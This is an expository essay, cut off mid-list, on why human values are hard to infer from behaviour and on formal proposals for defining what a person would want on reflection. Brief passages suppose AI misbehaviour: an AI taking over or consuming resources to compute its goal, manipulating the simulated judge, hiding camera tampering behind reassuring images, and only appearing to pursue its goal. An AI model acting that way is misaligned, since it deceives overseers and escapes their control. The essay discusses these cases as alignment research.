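Dana is on a diet. She never buys cake but eats it whenever a friend offers her some. Most people would say she wants to keep to her diet but has trouble resisting temptation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour like hers is equally consistent with any other account of what she wants.

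They describe a person with two functions. The reward function *R* scores each action in each situation and represents what she wants. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy *π*, which specifies what she does in every situation, and it contains all her rationality and all her biases. A pair fits her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = *π*. At least five pairs fit Dana's:

| Planner | Reward function | Dana, on this account |
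|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, but gives in when cake is in front of her | Favours keeping to the diet | Wants to diet and is weak-willed |
| Always takes the best action | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Wants cake from friends but not from shops |
| Always takes the worst action | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Wants the opposite of everything she does |
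| Follows a fixed script, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Treats any reward as the weak-willed planner would treat its negative | Favours breaking the diet | Wants to break her diet, but manages it only among friends |

The construction in the last row works for every pair of planner *p* and reward function *R*. Let −*p* be the planner that responds to any reward function as *p* would respond to its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the reversed pair produces the same behaviour. If Dana's behaviour fits a rational agent with reward *R*, it also fits a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −*R*.

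More observation of Dana wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI knows her whole policy from the start. Asking her wouldn't help either, because her answer is one more action, and an anti-rational Dana would say that she wants to diet because she doesn't want to say it. The possible harm is large, because whatever the AI does on her behalf, under some reward function that fits her behaviour it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

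### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any pair that fits Dana's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward reproduces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three artificial pairs in the middle of the table consist of the policy and a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.

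The sensible pair needs more detail, because it has to specify which of Dana's actions are lapses and how strongly the sight of cake affects her in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of someone's values would have to state how much of each offer was bias.

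The argument is strongest for the reversed pair, which needs only two minus signs, so simplicity can hardly separate *R* from −*R*. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the artificial ones, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as irrational. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair was the shortest. They exclude such languages as unreasonable but give no precise test for deciding which languages are unreasonable.

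People still regularly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people didn't learn these assumptions from observing behaviour. They call them normative assumptions.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision can also help. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The action is the same, but the calculations behind it differ. To use this, an observer has to know which parts of Alice's brain stand for the cards and which for Bob's manner. (Armstrong's later procedure for combining partial preferences and June Ku's brain-based attribution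 of values both look inside the head in this way.)

### What remains open when the planner is known

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of reward functions from behaviour, assumes a particular planner. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational planner, which makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This assumption rules out the possibility that Dana is anti-rational, but it still doesn't determine the reward function.

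Suppose Ines can spend each year waiting, which is worth 0 to her, or training as a pilot. A year of training costs her 5, and every later year of flying is worth 3. She values each year at 0.9 times the one before, and for simplicity her career never ends. Training is then worth −5 + 27 = 22 to her. A woman who enjoys training at 4 and values flying at only 2 a year also gets 4 + 18 = 22, and the two behave identically. In general, behaviour can't distinguish a reward function *r* from

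*r′*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* · *E*[*h*(*s′*)] − *h*(*s*),

where *a* is an action in situation *s*, *s′* is the situation that follows, *β* is the discount factor (0.9 here), and *h* attaches any number at all to each situation. For Ines, *h* is 0 before she qualifies and 10 afterwards.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two reward functions predict the same behaviour only while the environment stays the same. Suppose airlines are about to stop hiring, and an AI has to predict what Ines would choose if she knew. She would wait if she dislikes training, but train anyway if she enjoys it. The AI therefore needs to know which is true to extrapolate her choice, even though it could imitate her current behaviour without knowing.

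How much uncertainty about the reward remains depends on the kind of data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives what unlimited amounts of each kind would reveal. Perfect behaviour reveals only which actions are best. Boltzmann-rational behaviour also reveals how much better they are, because the person more often makes mistakes that lose little reward, but it leaves the ambiguity in Ines's case. If people instead compare short stretches of behaviour, and their mistakes follow the same pattern, their answers determine the reward for everything that can actually happen. Error-free comparisons reveal less, since they give only an order. Noisy answers lose this advantage if the mistakes don't follow the assumed pattern.

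Skalse and colleagues also prove a stronger limit on transfer. If the reward for an action can depend on its outcome, behaviour determines only the average reward over the possible outcomes, weighted by their current probabilities. If those probabilities change, the average under the inferred reward function could be anything.

A person may also still be learning what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) first assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn her best option but not how she values the rest. For example, a filmgoer who settles on thrillers may never show whether she likes comedies almost as much. If she keeps choosing in the Boltzmann pattern while her estimates of her own tastes improve, the observer can recover all her rewards, provided he knows their sum.

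### Assumptions that close the gap

If the planner, the discount factor and the person's beliefs are all known, any of several further assumptions can determine the reward function. Rawat and Rust describe using an anchor, an action whose reward the analyst claims to know in each situation. For Ines, it would be enough to know that waiting is worth 0 and that she could retire at any time for 0. If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even if the model fits her behaviour perfectly. The analyst can instead assume the reward follows a formula with only a few unknown numbers.

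Observing the same person in two environments that work differently enough can also determine the reward up to a constant. Watching Ines after the airlines stopped hiring would show whether she enjoys training. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) lists related work that narrows the possibilities with several environments, discount factors or experts. None of this would help with Dana, because her planner is unknown.

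Beliefs make values harder to infer, because an agent's model of the world is itself only partly identifiable from its behaviour, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) emphasises. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption implies that the woman who drinks bleach because she thinks it is water likes bleach. It rules out the errors that an extrapolation should correct. An analyst can also assume what people want and infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win and inferred what they believed about where to serve.

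The assumed planner may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate problem from ambiguity, and doubt that either can be fully eliminated outside very narrow domains. The standard planners leave out well-documented habits, such as giving too much weight to the near future. A model can fit behaviour well despite this error. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a standard model of noisy rationality can explain any policy that gives every action some chance. If Dana occasionally broke her own pattern, such a model could fit her behaviour perfectly by assigning her a stronger liking for cake when a friend is offering it.

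### Removing mistakes from choices

Economists face the same problem when they try to judge what is good for people from what they choose. Suppose Dana takes cake when it comes first on a cafeteria counter and fruit when fruit comes first. Behavioural welfare economists commonly treat such inconsistency as a mistake and reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this "preference purification" models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which they find implausible as psychology and as philosophy.

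The cafeteria case supports them. If Dana had misread a calorie label, better reasoning would correct her choice. But she may just feel more like cake when she sees it first, which involves no error of reasoning. If there is no error, there is no reason to expect a consistent preference behind her choices.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On this account, purified preferences are ones corrected to fit together, and she needn't have an inner agent who already holds them. This answers the psychological objection but doesn't determine which correction to make, since Dana would be equally coherent if she always took the cake or always took the fruit.

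The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had earlier proposed another method that doesn't require an inner agent. They count one option as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the second when both are available. If Dana takes cake over a stale bun wherever they stand on the counter, cake ranks above the bun. Cake and fruit stay unranked, like Nadia's jobs in Lisbon and Oslo.

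This partial ordering reflects only what her choices show, but it may be too sparse to guide an AI. It is also wrong when a person makes the same mistake every time. An analyst can set aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding, such as choosing the bleach, but identifying those choices requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### When the description of the world changes

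Even if an AI has established what a person values, those values refer to things in her picture of the world, and extrapolation may replace that picture with a better one. This creates what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent trained in classical physics is meant to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it could no longer tell which states meet its goal.

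A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory changes. But designers want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on its inputs may manipulate them instead.

De Blanc instead explores translating between the two models. Let *U* score the states of the old model, and let *φ* map each state of the new model to a set of probabilities over old states. Each new state then gets the expected score of the old states it maps to. He chooses *φ* and a second map in the other direction so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the original model predicts. The two models should also predict the same observations.

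He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the four-square corridor to the same end of the five-square one, and treated the new middle square as about half the old second square and half the old third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

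The example works because the two corridors have almost the same structure. The method covers only models with a finite number of states, and becomes impractical when there are many. It would also be little help to a woman who wants her father's soul to be at peace and then stops believing in souls. If nothing in her new view of the world behaves as a soul did, matching structures can't show what her wish should become. She might decide that she had cared about his memory, or about whether he died reconciled with his family, or that nothing is left to want. Making that decision is part of reflecting on her values, so an AI can't finish the translation before the reflection starts.

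### Are preferences the right starting material?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, challenges the practice of starting from preferences. It rejects the view that an AI should satisfy, as far as possible, the preferences of the person it serves, or the combined preferences of many people if it serves them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that preferences are basic, whether for describing people, learning what they value, or setting a standard for what an AI should do. Kanwal and Tran add that people's preferences exist at several levels, from passing wants to long-term commitments, so it is unclear which level should have authority.

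Dana is on a diet and prefers refusing cake to buying it. She may be dieting because a doctor warned her about her heart, or because she promised her sister. If the doctor turns out to have been wrong, she loses her reason to diet in the first case but not in the second. Someone who knows only her preference can't work out what she would want if she knew about the doctor's mistake.

A defender of preferences can answer that a sufficiently detailed set of them would capture the difference. If Dana is dieting because she made a promise, she would prefer to keep dieting even if cake were harmless. This is true in principle, but it requires Dana to have preferences about situations she has never considered, and she may not have any until she reflects.

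It is better for an extrapolation to treat preferences as evidence than as the final standard. It can also use the reasons people give, as the Beisbart model does by starting from the sentences a person accepts. Reasons provide more of the information an extrapolation needs, but they don't avoid the problem in the cake example. If Dana says she is dieting for her heart, the AI still has to decide whether she is reporting her reason, repeating what her doctor likes to hear or deceiving herself, and her behaviour may fit all three.

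## Can "what an agent would want on reflection" be defined mathematically?

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line definition. Let *U*(*w*) be how good a person would judge the world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection, and have an AI choose the action with the highest expected *U*. To make this mathematical, "a person" and "an idealised process of reflection" must be replaced with exact objects. Paul Christiano's first attempt is complete enough to write as a program, apart from its input data, but only because it leaves the philosophical questions to a simulated person. Most of the other attempts describe the reflection in more detail but leave more of their functions unspecified.

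### A simulated person with an unlimited computer

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines utility as the output of a simulated person who deliberates with unlimited computing power. Christiano claims that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He doesn't think it solves the problem of controlling AI.

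Suppose researchers choose a thoughtful volunteer called Priya and record what her brain receives and how it responds. Write the recorded inputs as *x*₁, …, *xₙ* and the responses as *y*₁, …, *yₙ*. Slightly simplified, the definition of the person is then

*H* = the shortest program that turns *x*₁, …, *xₙ* into *y*₁, …, *yₙ*.

Writing this down doesn't require understanding Priya's brain or carrying out the search. A second object, *T*, is the computer she will use. Christiano explains in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, that *T* could be the standard mathematical definition of a computer or a version of Python with unlimited memory.

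The simulated Priya is at a terminal connected to *T*. She will probably begin by simulating a pleasant place to live and some colleagues to work with. They can then spend centuries on moral philosophy. *U* is the number between 0 and 1 that she enters at the end.

*U* can guide the AI's choice among many actions even though it is a single number. With unlimited computing power, Priya can simulate worlds like ours, find the AI in them and see what it does. She enters a high number if she approves, so an AI that aims to make *U* high has a reason to do what she would approve of. She could even reserve the high numbers for an AI that replaces itself with a better design.

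The AI doesn't have to run the simulation either. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares *U* to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. That number is easy to define, and mathematicians can estimate it closely even though nobody could count the primes one by one. Similarly, we can be fairly sure that Priya would enter a low number if the AI tortured people. Christiano hopes that a capable AI could reason about her as we do.

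The proposal assumes very little about Priya's present values. Her preferences can be circular at first, and she can sort them out later. The proposal assumes coherence only at the end, because an AI that maximises the expected value of one number acts as if she had finally ranked every future, even if she would rather have left some unranked.

### Could the AI work out what the definition implies?

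A commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubts that people's ability to reason about *U* means the AI can too. Suppose the researchers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of Priya's recordings, a short code computed from the data that can't feasibly be turned back into it. They define *H* by a search that first recovers the recordings from the hash. If the hash is long enough, the definition still identifies Priya, and people who know where the hash came from can still tell that torture would score badly. An AI that can't break the hash can't learn this from the definition. In the original version, the AI has the recordings themselves, but it might still be unable to extract a usable model of a person from them.

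Christiano replies that the AI can look outside the definition by noticing that its makers built it from a human being, and then watching people or asking them. The commenter wonders what the AI would ask, since nobody knows how to formalise "torture". Christiano also has doubts about this step, because the AI would have to treat its observations of the world as evidence about the result of a mathematical calculation.

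Until the AI understands its goal, it also has no moral guidance. Another commenter worries that the AI might consume the universe to get the computing power it needs to find out what *U* is. A defender answers that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would raise *U* could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This is plausible if the AI learns about *U* and about gaining power at the same rate, but it might learn how to gain power first.

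### What could go wrong inside the simulation

The designers want the AI to raise *U* by doing things Priya approves of, but it might instead raise *U* by getting her to adopt a standard that is easy to meet. One commenter proposes that the simulation take no input from the AI, and that Priya be as careful about running a copy of the AI as about running any other dangerous program. But she has to study the AI's conduct to score it, so she would have to find a safe way to do that herself.

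Her deliberation could also go wrong without any interference. Someone who spent a lifetime locked in a box with one obvious moral question might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replies that Priya can make her surroundings pleasant. But he concedes that a person who finds herself with infinitely powerful computers will realise she is hypothetical, and may then change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If she concludes that self-interest is the right morality, she could direct the AI to serve her simulated self instead of the real Priya. Her early choices about where to live and whom to create might affect every later conclusion.

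She might also never finish. Christiano worries that she could accidentally start a calculation that runs forever and freezes the terminal. A safety device could stop any calculation after a million years, but he wants her to be able to run calculations of any length, and no general test can distinguish very long calculations from endless ones. One commenter suggests defining *T* to include such a test. Mathematicians can define a machine like that even though nobody could build one, but it would make *U* harder for the AI to reason about.

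Finally, the shortest program that fits the recordings might not be an accurate model of Priya. Christiano argues that small errors in a model of her brain would lead to wrong predictions, so enough data would rule them out. But the recordings all come from ordinary life, so they don't rule out a program that matches her in all of them and then behaves differently than she would after a century at the terminal. The shortest program could also be one that simulates a whole universe whose inhabitants produce Priya's recordings in order to control the answer.

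*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that any simplification of the brain is implicitly a moral decision. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity for hunger may be part of what makes people care about suffering. A modeller who searches for the shortest program avoids this choice only if the recordings cover everything relevant, and someone still has to decide whom and what to record.

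### Judgment as a fixed point

Many of these problems come from putting one person in a very strange place for a very long time. Christiano later proposed a definition in which nobody thinks for more than a few days at a stretch. As Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* sets it out, let *J* be a function that answers questions, and let *R*(*Q*, *J*) be the answer Priya would give to question *Q* after a few days' work, if she could consult *J* about any other question that occurred to her. Then *J* represents her considered judgment if

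*J*(*Q*) = *R*(*Q*, *J*) for every *Q*.

For example, Priya's considered judgment about chess is perfect if she handles each small step correctly. To decide whether White can win from some position, she lists White's moves and asks *J* about the position after each one. *J*'s answers come from the same process applied to those positions, and so on down to checkmates, which she can recognise herself.

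Such a *J* is a reflective equilibrium, a fixed point of Priya's own thinking. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists, given that questions and answers are files of limited size and *J* can answer at random. The randomness is needed because Priya might be contrary about some question and always say the opposite of what *J* says. No definite answer is then stable, because "yes" from *J* produces "no" from her, and vice versa. But if *J* says "yes" half the time, she also says "yes" half the time, so her answers match *J*'s in frequency.

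Some solutions to the equation are bad. If a chess position can repeat forever, the judgment "White wins" may be stable only because the judgment at each repetition relies on the one at the next. A worse case is an answer that makes anyone who reads it give that same answer to whatever she was asked. A *J* that always returned this answer would satisfy the equation. Christiano expects that Priya could prevent this by checking her reasoning in enough detail, but her checks would have to remove more errors than they introduce. She would also have to be capable of asking how to approach a question. A four-year-old with access to her own considered judgment would still know nothing about political economy, because she wouldn't think to ask this. He thinks adults may be past that threshold, but admits that scepticism is reasonable.

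An AI could approximate *J* by predicting Priya's answers. Most of the time it gives its prediction, but in about 1% of cases she works through the question herself, consulting the current predictions, and the AI learns from her answer. If the predictions become perfect, they satisfy the equation. In Christiano's first version, the training questions were random strings, nearly all gibberish, so a predictor could score almost perfectly and still get every sensible question wrong. He therefore has the predictor generate training questions that resemble the ones it will face.

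### Handing the question to a later self

Nearly ten years after his original proposal, Christiano revised it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report he co-wrote. He had two main reasons. An AI might become powerful without being able to reason about a definition as abstract as his original one. And the people in that definition live so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

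In the revised version, Priya judges only what she is in a position to judge. She can't tell whether some civilisation in the year 3000 is a good one. But she may be able to say which of several possible Priyas, a year from now, she would trust to think about it. One who spent the year in safety, reading and arguing with friends, is a better choice than one who spent it under pressure. That later Priya chooses a delegate in turn:

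*h*₀ → *h*₁ → *h*₂ → … → *h_N*.

The last delegate understands far more than Priya does, and her evaluation determines the utility. All the candidates live under the AI's protection in futures it could bring about. Ideally, nothing distinguishes them from real people, so none of them has a reason to think she is hypothetical. The AI needs only simple predictions about people and the kind of predictions about the future that it would need anyway to gain power.

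The last delegate may still live in a future so unlikely or unfamiliar that the AI predicts her badly. She may also have a reason to lie. If she realises that the AI made a serious mistake early on and says so, the AI will choose another future and she will never exist. Christiano says it isn't clear how to handle this. A commenter in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* worries that the AI would satisfy wants that people have but wish they didn't, such as a desire to get ahead by hurting others.

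The revision also requires the AI to report its predictions honestly. A model that predicts camera images may have information that someone has tampered with the camera and still show its users images of happy people. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem of training an AI to report such hidden knowledge. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs of how an agent's decisions and its surroundings affect one another. Their work makes one of Christiano's assumptions precise, but a builder would still need a training method that satisfied it.

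### Reading a person's own criteria from her brain

All of Christiano's definitions treat the person as a source of answers, without describing how she reasons. June Ku's metaethical.ai, released in 2019 as code written in the language of set theory, includes a description of that reasoning. Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as roughly the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions and avoided unrelated distortions of its values.

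The calculation starts from a causal model of the brain and searches for the decision algorithm that best explains it, by matching physical states to beliefs, preferences and choices. It then assigns meanings to those states. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku explains that sense data refer to their own occurrence, and that logical and causal combinations of them make up all other content. An AI needs something like this to identify what a person's thought about cake refers to in the world.

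The next step is to find higher-order criteria, which a person uses to decide what to value or how to decide. Mary, who wishes she didn't desire cake, may have a criterion that she should drop desires that make her ill. If she loses her taste for cake by applying this criterion, the change counts, but it is a distortion if a bout of flu causes it.

Any simulation of Mary's future has to put her in some situation, which will influence her. Ku therefore simulates many continuations of her brain and combines the results by something like a parliamentary vote. A condition called agential identity is meant to ensure that these continuations still have Mary's dispositions.

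The 2019 version only ranked outcomes. A commenter asked how it would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, which a ranking alone doesn't determine. Ku agreed that the utility functions would have to cover lotteries.

### Is "distortion" defined in a circle?

Another of Ku's commenters objects that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku answers that a distortion is any change of values that does not come from satisfying the agent's higher-order criteria. This definition isn't circular, because it depends only on what caused the change, not on whether the new values are good. A program could therefore distinguish Mary's decision from her flu without knowing whether she should eat cake.

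The difficulty comes when the criteria themselves change. Suppose sleepless nights wore down the cult member who approves of obeying his leader. His conversion is a distortion if the program starts from his brain before he joined, but if it starts from his brain afterwards, obeying the leader satisfies his criteria and a rescue by his family may count as the distortion. To reject the new criterion, the program would need another one that he still holds. Ku accepts that we can assess a criterion only by another criterion or, if it applies to itself, by itself.

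The chain of assessment therefore ends in criteria that are not assessed or that meet their own standards. Ku's definition avoids circularity by relying on the standards a brain has at one moment, so any flaws in those standards carry over to the definition. Ku suspects that in humans these standards amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, but the formal definition does not specify whether they do.

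Earlier in the calculation, the program also has to decide which interpretation of Mary's brain is best, so that it can separate her criteria from her mere associations. This decision requires normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. In the LessWrong discussion of the same talk, a commenter prefers Christiano's 2012 definition because it depends less on a particular view of what morality is. The commenter also asks about people whose position in a status game makes them want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. If that wish were among their highest criteria, Ku's procedure would presumably have to respect it.

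### Changing the question in a real office

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which she developed in posts from 2022 and 2023, needs no model of a brain. Suppose Priya's computer contains a long file of random data, called the question. She works for a fixed period, such as a day, and then saves a file called the answer. QACI specifies the answer she would have saved if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a utility function.

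The definition covers all programs that could generate a universe like ours and gives simpler ones more weight. In each universe, it identifies simple ways to read the question and answer files off the physical state of the world. It then replaces the question, runs the physics forward and reads the new answer. Because the original question file is long and random, it probably occurs in very few places. Priya can also reply with a question for another run of the same day, so a series of Priyas can pass notes to one another and reflect for much longer than a day. The process stops when one gives a final answer.

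She keeps her body, her office and her colleagues, which avoids many worries about simulated brains. But if she expects random data and finds a clear question about ethics, she can tell that she is in the altered version. Arbital raises the same problem for considered judgment. A person who flips 100,000 coins and sees them spell out a meaningful question may reasonably infer that something suspicious is going on. The search could also find the file in the wrong place, for example in a simulation that someone built to influence the answer.

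### Starting from preferences as they are

Caspar Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2016) leaves out the reflection. He represents the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and treats agents as patterns in the grid. For each pattern *s*, he uses Bayes' theorem to infer a probability for each utility function *u* it might have. The value of a world *w* is then, in outline,

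*V*(*w*) = Σ*ₛ* Σ*ᵤ* *P*(*u* | *s*) · *u*(*w*), with *P*(*u* | *s*) proportional to *P*(*s* | *u*) · *P*(*u*).

This formula adds up the preferences of everything in the world that has any. It requires a common scale for different agents' utilities and a rule for which patterns count, since even a thermostat is a pattern. Most of the problem of inferring values from behaviour lies in defining *P*(*s* | *u*), the probability of finding such a pattern if it has the utility function *u*. The bleach-drinker gets what she actually wants only if that term separates her beliefs from her values.

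Stuart Armstrong's 2019 agenda for synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function allows a small amount of idealisation. Its raw material is partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her own mental models between situations that differ in only a few respects. Armstrong would add her reactions to short hypothetical questions, and then combine everything in a weighted sum:

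*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. Suppose Mary's desire for cake has a weight of 3, her desire to stay healthy has a weight of 2, and the two are otherwise equal. Her desire for cake then outweighs her desire to stay healthy. If her wish to be rid of the desire for cake halves that desire's weight to 1.5, her desire to stay healthy outweighs it.

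Meta-preferences can also concern the procedure, and some of these can't be satisfied. If Mary wants all her meta-preferences ignored, following that wish means ignoring it. Armstrong wants default rules for such conflicts that lead to an adequate utility function, and he doesn't claim that there is one right way to resolve them. He keeps the hypothetical questions short because long reflection might lead a person to values she would now reject. Short questions make the utility function less dependent on an imagined future self, but they also leave in mistakes that longer thought would have corrected.

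### Why not leave the definition in English?

Large language models might make a mathematical definition unnecessary, because they can be given the goal in ordinary language. The LessWrong post *Alignment* proposes telling a capable model to do what a named person would have wanted after considering the matter carefully for a while. The better a model understands language, the better it should understand this goal. A commenter objects that a model trained only to continue internet text would produce whatever text usually follows such an instruction. Asked for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant, it would most accurately continue the text with fiction, since nobody has real ones. Further training can make a model follow instructions instead of continuing text, but its developers then have to know whether it pursues the goal or only appears to.

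The English version also leaves "for a while" undefined. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the hypothesis behind many such proposals, which is that a given person's values would converge to some utility function if she had the appropriate time and resources. "Appropriate" is also undefined. One commenter on the English proposal suspects that extrapolated values change in a fairly stable direction at first, say for someone twice as clever who thinks for ten times as long, but have no single limit. He would therefore stop at a moderate improvement, which means the designer must also choose the stopping point.

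### Which parts are mathematical?

| Proposal | Input | Idealised process | Stopping point | Output | Coherence assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2012 | Recordings of one brain | A simulated person thinks with an unlimited computer | She enters a number | One number | None at the start, but the number makes the final ranking complete |
| Considered judgment | One person's way of answering questions | A few days' thought, with access to her other considered answers | Thinking again changes no answer | An answer to every question | Each answer survives her own reflection |
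| Christiano's revision | A present person's choice of delegate | A chain of later selves | The last delegate | A utility for each future | Each self trusts the next |
| Ku | A causal model of a brain | Many continuations revise their values | They satisfy their criteria as well as they can | A combined utility function | Changes follow from the agent's own criteria |
| QACI | A question file and an answer file | A day's work on a different question, repeated if necessary | Someone gives a final answer | A utility function | None at the start |
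| Oesterheld | The physical state of a world | None | No reflection to stop | A total value for each world | A utility function can describe each agent |
| Armstrong, 2019 | Partial preferences and meta-preferences | Weighting and adding | The synthesis has used them all | One utility function | None at the start, and default rules settle conflicts |

Christiano's 2012 definition has the fewest gaps. *H*, *T* and their interaction are mathematical, and the missing recordings are data that someone could collect. But nobody has shown that *H* is Priya or that she would do the job well. QACI is similar. Leake can write the search and the replacement in mathematics, but the definition requires choosing a measure of simplicity and assumes that the simplest reading of the files is the intended one.

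The fixed-point equation in considered judgment is exact, but *R* stands for a living person. The chain of delegates in Christiano's revision is easy to write down, but the AI's honest account of what each delegate would say is a placeholder. Ku's code covers the most steps of reflection, but it takes the model of the brain and the AI's description of the world as given, and the standards for a good interpretation of a brain are substantive choices.

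Oesterheld's use of Bayes' theorem and his sum are mathematical, but the prior *P*(*u*) and the likelihood *P*(*s* | *u*) are largely unspecified. Armstrong's agenda is the least formal. Adding up the partial preferences is trivial, but nobody yet has a procedure for finding them in a brain, setting their initial weights or choosing the default rules.

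## Which idealised version of the agent should count?

The proposals so far idealise people in very different ways, from Armstrong's short hypothetical questions to Priya's centuries with an unlimited computer. Critics of ideal-advisor theories have given several reasons to expect these idealised people to want different things, so a designer may not be able to simply use whichever version is easiest to compute. Some critics also doubt that a fully informed version of a person is possible.

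### Can one mind compare all the lives it might lead?

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions. One is that a person's good must have some link to what moves her, and the other is that her motives improve when she understands the facts. Suppose Clara could become a nun or a touring jazz singer. On a full-information account, the better life for her is the one she would want for herself if she knew everything about both. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls this approach unworkable. Part of his case runs roughly as follows:

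1. To compare two lives properly, Clara has to know what each is like from the inside.
2. She can learn this about some lives only by living them.
3. Living one life can leave her unable to experience the other as she would have without it.
4. So no version of Clara can know both lives fully and compare them from a single point of view.

If Clara lives the two lives one after the other, her forty years of prayer will affect how she experiences the jazz club. Sobel therefore considers an ideal Clara who forgets each life before she starts the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But this Clara might remember loving the convent only as an adult remembers loving a toy, which is a poor guide to what the love was like. Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad. A designer could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody who stayed sane through it would be similar enough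 to Clara to speak for her.

Sobel also objects that Clara's outlook changes over time, so there is a different ideal Clara for each moment of her life, and they may give conflicting advice. His last objection is that an ideal Clara who has known far better lives might see the real Clara as most of us would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the real Clara would be better off dead. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel argues that the limitations these theories remove from the ideal agent help shape people's capacity to value things as they do.

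Rosati (1995), who calls these accounts "Ideal Advisor" accounts, also doubts that such an advisor is possible. Norlin (1995) explains Rosati's argument in a review. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that it had no character of its own with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this advisor is hard to imagine.

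The pseudonymous writer gwern collects several replies to Sobel in *Against utilitarianism*. Anton Tupa rejects the first premise because he thinks an advisor could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell accepts rough comparisons, since people can rank ice-cream flavours without perfect precision. gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on the advisor never making a mistake, a standard no moral theory could meet.

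Living a life can also make someone a worse judge of it, so the inside view does not always deserve authority. In the comments on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, Yudkowsky points out that if he were a heroin addict he would think heroin an excellent idea, but that this gives nobody a reason to supply him with it now. Clara still needs a way to tell whether forty years in a convent would improve her judgement of that life or distort it as an addiction would.

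The appeal to rough comparisons works only if there is a correct comparison for them to approximate. An AI can tolerate errors about which life Clara would prefer if a fully informed Clara is at least possible, or if some other fact makes one life better for her. Otherwise, it may be more accurate to say that the two lives have no ranking. One of gwern's commenters suggests this for cases where well-informed versions of a person disagree about which life to recommend. The commenter compares it to baldness, where a good definition leaves borderline cases unclassified.

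### Why should she take the advice?

Rosati's other argument grants that the advisor is possible and asks why anyone should listen:

1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about.
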